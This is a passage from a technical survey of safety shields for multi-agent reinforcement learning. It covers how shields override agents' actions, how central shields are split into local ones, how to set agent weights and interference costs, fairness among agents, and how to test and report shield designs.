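Here $m_i$ is 1 for a car on the ramp and 0 for one on the highway, and $x_i/L$ is the fraction of the ramp that the car has covered (zero on the highway). The car's speed is $v_i$, its distance to the car ahead is $d_i$, and $t_h$ is a desired gap of 1.2 seconds. A small random number $\sigma_i$ breaks ties. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 80 m along a 100 m ramp and 30 m behind the next car, scores $0.5+0.8+0=1.3$. A highway car at the same speed and 15 m behind the next one scores 0.69, so the ramp car has priority. The score measures how little room a car has and does not account for the urgency of its journey.

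The computer, which the paper calls a safety supervisor, checks the highest-scoring car first. It predicts the traffic over the next few steps and replaces the car's proposed action if it leads to a conflict. It then checks the next car, treating the paths of the cars already checked as fixed. Six cars with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, but this procedure considers at most 30 individual ones. In the densest traffic tested, it took about 28 milliseconds, and the cars chose a new action every 200 milliseconds.

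The supervisor can override even the car with the highest priority. When it checks that car, it assumes that the lower-priority cars will repeat their previous actions. Suppose the top-priority car is on a ramp and proposes to speed up into a gap, while a highway car proposes to slow down and let it in. If the highway car's previous action was to hold its speed, the supervisor may predict a collision and override the ramp car, even though the two proposals are safe together.

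The supervisor picks the replacement action with the largest safety margin, regardless of how far it departs from the proposed action, so it may slow a car down when holding its speed would have been safe. The supervisor could instead use an interference cost to choose among all replacements whose margin is large enough.

### Splitting a central shield

Agents that cannot communicate need lists of permitted actions that are safe in every combination. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) derives such lists from a central shield. For each situation, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action, then tries to add actions to each agent's list in turn. It accepts an action only if every new combination is safe and all the agents can still work out the shield's next state from what they observe.

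When blue is in cell 2 of the corridor, orange is in cell 4 and cell 3 is empty, only the joint action (right, left) is unsafe. If the algorithm starts from (stay, stay) and extends blue's list first, blue gets all three actions. Orange's list can then include "stay" and "right", but not "left", because blue might move right at the same time. The lists allow six of the eight safe joint actions, and orange cannot enter cell 3 from this position even when blue stays.

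The paper compares this to giving one agent the right of way. The starting action matters too. If the algorithm starts from (stay, left), blue loses "right" even though its turn comes first. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (Melcer, 2025) describes lists to which no further action can be added without breaking the safety rule. Both ways of splitting the corridor have this property, so the property does not determine which robot should give way.

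Agent weights can help with this choice, but they are no longer enough. A central shield intervenes only when both robots propose to enter cell 3, whereas a split shield restricts one of them all the time. Suppose blue has a weight of 2 and wants to enter on 20% of visits to this position, while orange has a weight of 1 and wants to enter on 60%. If their proposals are independent, the average costs per visit are:

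| Shield | Orange gives way | Blue gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Split | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The central shield should stop orange, which has the lower weight, but the split shield should restrict blue, because blue rarely tries to enter the cell. A designer who splits a shield therefore needs to estimate how often each agent would use the action that the shield would block.

These costs may not appear in any record. If the lists act as pre-shields, orange cannot propose "left", so the log shows no overrides and an interference cost of zero. To capture this loss, the designer could record what each controller would have chosen without the restriction and assign a cost to the difference. Melcer and colleagues used post-shields in their experiments, which do record overrides, with a learner penalty of −10. But an agent is then also penalized for proposals that would have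 been safe given what the other agent did.

In Melcer and colleagues' grid-map tests with two agents, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the split shield allowed 22.07. These averages include many situations in which the agents are far apart, but the shields restrict actions mainly when the agents are close together. Neither kind of shield allowed collisions, and there was no consistent difference in reward. The largest reward gap was on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, where agents earned 88.4 with the central shield and 80.3 with the split one.

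Splitting the central shield took less than 30 seconds, but computing it took about five minutes, and it initially had 71,130 states for only two agents. The method removes the need for agents to communicate, but the central shield still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Relying on other agents' guarantees

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling give each agent its own shield instead of using a central one. In their main example, a line of cars must keep every gap above 0 and below 200 m. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it. Their method therefore computes the shields in a fixed order, assuming for each one that the agents earlier in the order keep their own guarantees. The rearmost car comes first and guarantees a safe gap to the car ahead, so the method can then assume that the next car will not be hit from behind.

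These guarantees make the following car responsible for each gap, as if overriding the leading car to protect that gap had an infinite cost. If the following car is a heavily loaded lorry, a central shield might speed up the leading car slightly so that the lorry does not have to brake, but the local shields cannot do this.

With three cars and the maximum gap reduced to 50 m, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local ones took 3 seconds. With the full 200 m range, the central computation was less than 3% complete when it was stopped after 12 hours. A single local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute and was reused for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

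Guarantees can be stricter than the overall safety rule. In a second example, ten chemical production units supply one another and two outside consumers. The overall rule is that no tank may overflow and the two tanks that supply the consumers must not run dry. To make local shields possible, the example extends the ban on running dry to all ten tanks. A shield may therefore override a unit to keep its tank from emptying even when the consumers have enough.

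The researchers wrote the guarantees by hand, and they call finding them "an art". Whoever writes the guarantees also decides which agents have to give way, before choosing any agent weights.

### When local choices add up

Local shields can exactly minimise a weighted sum of overrides if the conflicts are separate. If agents A and B are in one conflict and agents C and D in another, and no safety rule links the two pairs, the lowest total cost is the sum of the lowest cost for each pair. One shield per pair is then as good as a central one for that step.

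This fails when an agent is in two conflicts at once. Suppose drone A is too close to both B and C, as in the earlier example, but the weights are 3 for A and 2 each for B and C. Moving A would solve both conflicts at a cost of 3. But a shield for A and B moves B, and a shield for A and C moves C, because 2 is less than 3 in each case. Together they override two drones at a cost of 4.

Resolving conflicts separately is also a problem if the cost is more than a sum over agents. In the filming example, stopping both camera drones added a surcharge because it left the site unwatched. If each camera drone meets a delivery drone in a different region, each region's shield stops its camera drone, and neither shield can include the surcharge in its cost.

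One way to keep a joint cost is to merge shields only when agents come close, as Xiao and colleagues' dynamic shields do, and to minimise the cost within each merged group. The groups have to stay small. Brorholt and colleagues note that these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety indefinitely. Another option, which they attribute to Zhang and Bastani (2019), is to switch only some agents to a safe backup policy, using a quick approximate search to choose a small enough group. This comes close to minimising the counting cost but still needs a central shield.

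*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) instead learns local shields from experience. It trains a network that gives each agent's possible actions a safety score between 0 and 1, and permits those above 0.5. The method scales each agent's scores so that its best action always gets a 1, so every agent always has at least one permitted action. It needs no model of the environment and substantially reduces safety violations, but it does not guarantee their absence. The training objective favors accurate safety predictions and more permitted actions, but does not weigh the actions one agent loses against those another loses.

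None of these local designs minimises a joint interference cost across all agents. The auction by Corbin and colleagues (2026), described in the section on agent weights, comes closer, but it divides a correction whose total size is already known. Even with an auction, a shield for drones in an aisle would still have to compute which combinations of actions are safe and what each would lead to later.

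## Choosing the cost values and testing the shield

Bharadwaj and colleagues leave the cost function to the designer and give no method for choosing its values. A designer can base agent weights on measured losses or an order of priority, or try several settings and compare the outcomes.

### Setting the agent weights

The designer can measure the loss from an override by running a simulation twice from the same starting point, with and without the override. Suppose that stopping drone A for one step delays deliveries by 12 seconds on average, and stopping drone B delays them by 4 seconds. The designer can then give A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1. If the drones also use 2,400 and 1,600 joules while they hover, and the designer counts 1,000 joules as one second of delay, the losses become 14.4 and 5.6 seconds, which gives whole-number weights of 18 and 7.

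The measurement should cover a single step, because the shield sums costs over steps. Using the delay from a whole four-step stop as the weight would make the shield count that delay four times. Averages also leave out circumstances, such as a nearly empty battery, that make some stops much worse than others.

A designer without measurements may still know which agents matter most. Weights that double at each rank reproduce a strict priority order, but that order may be more extreme than the designer wants. Asking which of two corrections the designer prefers in particular conflicts can help. Suppose a fleet has one medical drone of weight $m$ and several parcel drones of weight $w$. If the designer would rather stop two parcel drones than the medical drone, but the medical drone rather than three parcel drones, then $2w < m < 3w$. Setting $m = 5$ and $w = 2$ satisfies both conditions. With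 more answers, a linear program can search for weights that satisfy all of them. If no such weights exist, either the designer has made a mistake or a weighted sum cannot express the preferences, as in the example of the two camera drones.

The remaining approach is to try a range of values. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* compares override costs of 5, 7 and 9 for traffic lights. All three eventually led to the same waiting times. The highest cost is less than twice the lowest, so a wider range might have revealed larger differences. The paper also varies how quickly the shield's model forgets old observations, which had less effect than the override cost.

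If safety is a hard constraint, every setting is equally safe within the model, so a designer can even compare settings while the agents are working. Adalat and colleagues do this for a related choice. Their shields rely on contracts, in which each agent keeps a promise that the others can count on. A program first checks which contracts guarantee safety. During training, it runs each of these for a block of episodes, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

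$$\text{recent average reward} + \text{a bonus for contracts with few recent trials}.$$

Older results count for less because the agents keep learning. The program switches contracts only between episodes, which preserves the safety guarantee. The same procedure could choose between sets of agent weights, but it would favour whatever raises the average reward, even if one agent's reward fell. For example, if two agents' rewards changed from 10 and 10 to 18 and 4, the average would rise from 10 to 11.

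### Scale and flip points

Multiplying all weights by ten does not affect a shield that only ranks safe corrections, whether it ranks them at a single step or over a deviation period.

Other changes to the weights can affect the choice even if they still rank the agents in the same order. Suppose a shield can either stop one drone once, at a cost of 5, or stop another drone four times, at a cost of 1 each time. It chooses the four stops, which cost 4 in total. If the designer adds 1 to both weights, the totals become 6 and 8, and the shield chooses the single stop.

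Scale does matter once the shield also weighs performance, because higher interference costs then make it override less often. Multiplying all interference costs by $k$ has the same effect as replacing the trade-off weight $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda' = \frac{k\lambda}{k\lambda + 1-\lambda}.$$

For $k=10$ and $\lambda=0.5$, this gives $\lambda'=10/11$, or about 0.91. The designer should therefore report the scale of both costs together with $\lambda$.

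It is also useful to know how far a weight can move before the shield chooses a different correction. Suppose an orange drone has weight $w$, all other drones have weight 1, and the shield can resolve a conflict in three ways:

| Correction | Overrides of orange | Overrides of other drones | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back only orange | 3 | 0 | $3w$ |
| Hold back orange briefly, then others | 1 | 3 | $w+3$ |
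| Hold back only the others | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The choice of correction changes at $w=1.5$, where $3w=w+3$, and again at $w=4$, where $w+3=7$. A designer who has chosen $w=2$ would therefore get the same result in this conflict with any other weight between 1.5 and 4. Testing weights of 1, 2 and 5 covers all three outcomes, whereas 2, 2.5 and 3 all produce the same one.

Flip points can also depend on the bound $b$ on consecutive errors. In the one-way aisle from the section on runs of overrides, the shield can stop drone A once or stop drone B up to four times. If A's weight is less than B's, the shield stops A for every value of $b$. If A's weight is more than four times B's, it always stops B. In between, the choice depends on $b$, so the designer has to justify both the weights and $b$.

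In a full game, the proposals that lead to the worst case can change with the weights. A correction may therefore be best at two weights but not at a weight between them, so the designer has to recompute the shield at several weights. For the warehouse with $b=2$, repeating Bharadwaj and colleagues' cost optimisation for ten sets of weights would take about 8.4 hours.

### Who bears the cost and who sets it

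A company that owns all the drones in a warehouse sets the weights and bears the losses itself, but on a road or in shared airspace, an operator may set weights whose effects fall on other people. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) distinguishes the operator's cost of enforcing a rule from the users' cost of complying with it. For example, controlling access may cost an operator more at an open-air concert than at a metro station. A smoking ban imposes a compliance cost only on smokers.

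The paper studies norms, which prohibit certain actions depending on what has happened so far. Agents cannot break these norms, so a norm works much like a pre-shield. Its cost function can represent the operator's costs, the users' costs or both. A shield designer could keep the two apart by giving agent $p$ the weight

$$w_p = e_p + \mu u_p,$$

where $e_p$ is the operator's cost of an override, $u_p$ is the user's loss and $\mu$ sets how much the user's loss counts. Suppose overriding drone X costs the operator 1 and its user 6, while overriding drone Y costs the operator 4 and its user 2. The shield overrides X if $\mu$ is below 0.75 and Y if it is above. An operator that ignores users' losses sets $\mu$ to zero and always stops X. If the operator asks users for their losses, they may exaggerate.

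Alechina and colleagues' main result is that finding a norm that achieves a given goal while costing at most $m$ at any step has the same worst-case complexity as finding one without regard to cost. Their proof adds a player to the game whose moves are sets of prohibitions. Once every move that costs more than $m$ is removed, the remaining problem is the standard one of deciding whether this player has a strategy that achieves the goal. If prohibiting more actions never lowers the cost, a binary search can find the lowest limit that such a norm can meet. With or without costs, the computing time grows at least exponentially in the worst case.

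The average cost per step is harder to minimise, and a best norm may not exist. In the paper's counterexample, a norm with $n$ memory states can achieve the goal at an average cost of $1/n$, so more memory always lowers the cost, but no norm with finite memory reaches zero. The paper proves that, for a restricted class of goals, there is always a norm whose average cost is within any chosen distance of the best possible.

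A low-cost norm can be very unfair. In the paper's road-crossing example, agent 1 travels north–south and agent 2 east–west, and they crash if both go at once. The goal is that agent 1 can keep crossing without a crash. A norm that lets them take turns achieves this, but so does one that stops agent 2 forever. The paper suggests that if agent 1 is an ambulance, stopping it could cost 100 and stopping agent 2 could cost 1. Taking turns would then have a highest step cost of 100 and an average of 50.5, while both figures would be 1 for stopping agent 2 forever. To protect agent 2, the designer has to include its crossings in the goal.

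### Testing cost functions on the same agents

A test of the cost function should vary only the cost function. The designer can run the same trained controllers behind shields that minimise the Boolean, counting and weighted costs, using the same safety rule, starting positions and random seeds. The controllers should not learn during this test, because penalties for overrides would change the actions they propose. A separate test can retrain them behind each shield.

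The shields should break ties at random, or the results will partly depend on the order in which a program lists the actions. The table shows the expected results for 100 separate meetings in the corridor, where the blue robot (weight 2) and the orange robot (weight 1) both propose to enter cell 3.

| Cost the shield minimises | Blue overridden | Orange overridden | Boolean total | Counting total | Weighted total |
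|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75 | 75 | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| Counting | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Weighted | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The weighted shield has the lowest or tied for lowest total on each of the three costs, but under it the orange agent gives way at every meeting. Results should therefore include the number of overrides per agent alongside accumulated cost. Accumulated costs are comparable between shields only if the designer scores all the shields with the same weights.

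The override rate also depends on how overrides are counted. If an agent has ten conflicts in 1,000 steps and the shield makes it give way in all of them, its override rate is 1% per step but 100% per conflict. A low rate may also mean that the agents have become too cautious, like those in ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' tests that stopped heading for their targets, so the designer should also check how many tasks the agents complete.

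A correct shield should allow no violations as long as its model holds, so the test needs a simulator more detailed than that model. Even if 200 independent runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per run, at 95% confidence. Counting violations also doesn't show whether agents can still move. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which studies single agents with unreliable sensors, therefore sorts runs into three outcomes: failure if the agent reaches an unsafe state, stuck if the shield blocks every action, and safe if neither happens within the time limit. The researchers tried nine safety thresholds with 200 runs per condition. They report the threshold with the fewest failures and use stuck runs only to break ties, so the reported threshold may often leave the agent stuck. A designer who picks the best of several settings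 should test it again on new runs, because the best result is likely to be partly luck.

The average length of a deviation period can be low even when a few periods are very long. For example, a hundred periods average two steps if each lasts two steps, but also if 99 last one step and one lasts 101. Reporting the longest period along with the average distinguishes these cases.

Task reward should exclude penalties for overrides and include the worst-off agent's result. Adalat and colleagues warn against using the number of permitted actions as a substitute for reward. A shield can permit many low-value actions while blocking the coordinated ones that earn the most reward. A stricter shield may also make coordination easier to learn.

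Synthesis time is more informative if the designer reports each stage separately, because changing the weights may require repeating only the last stage. The time the shield takes per decision also matters, especially if it plans while the agents are moving.

Tests have to repeat both training and evaluation. Running one trained controller many times shows how much results vary with starting positions and chance events, but training again might produce a different controller. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues repeated each experiment in ten independent runs, each with ten evaluation episodes after training. Using the same seeds for every shield lets the designer compare the shields run by run, which removes some of the noise.

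The test should also violate the assumption about errors. For a shield computed with $b=2$, the designer can make the controllers produce between one and six wrong joint proposals in a row. Whether a proposal is wrong depends on the shield's previous output, so the test program has to choose each proposal during the test. Safety should hold throughout, but the cost may rise after the second error. The designer can also repeat the same short conflicts before and after three consecutive errors to check whether permanently losing Bharadwaj and colleagues' cost guarantee raises the cost of later corrections.

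### What the main papers measured

| Paper | Measured | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Size of the game, synthesis time | Weights, override rates, costs incurred, comparison of cost functions |
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Collisions, reward, steps to the target | Override rate per agent, effect of the shield's penalty |
| *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* | Waiting time, share of steps with an override, synthesis time | Joint interference cost across junctions |
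| Brorholt and colleagues (single controller) | Task cost, number of overrides | Spread between runs |
| Adalat and colleagues | Team reward with 95% confidence intervals, number of safe contracts | Cost of the actions that the shields rule out |

None of these papers compares Boolean, counting and weighted costs on the same group of agents. They also use different tasks, so their results cannot be combined to make the comparison.

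Adalat and colleagues' experiments could be a starting point for a common test. They ran 15 variants of learning algorithms on six existing multi-agent environments, including trains, warehouse robots and a line of cars, and published their code. Their program considered up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390 as safe. Because their shields remove unsafe actions before the agents choose, a test of interference costs would need to add post-shields, agent weights and a record of each override. It would also need environments whose central shields are small enough to compute, which probably means starting with two or three agents.
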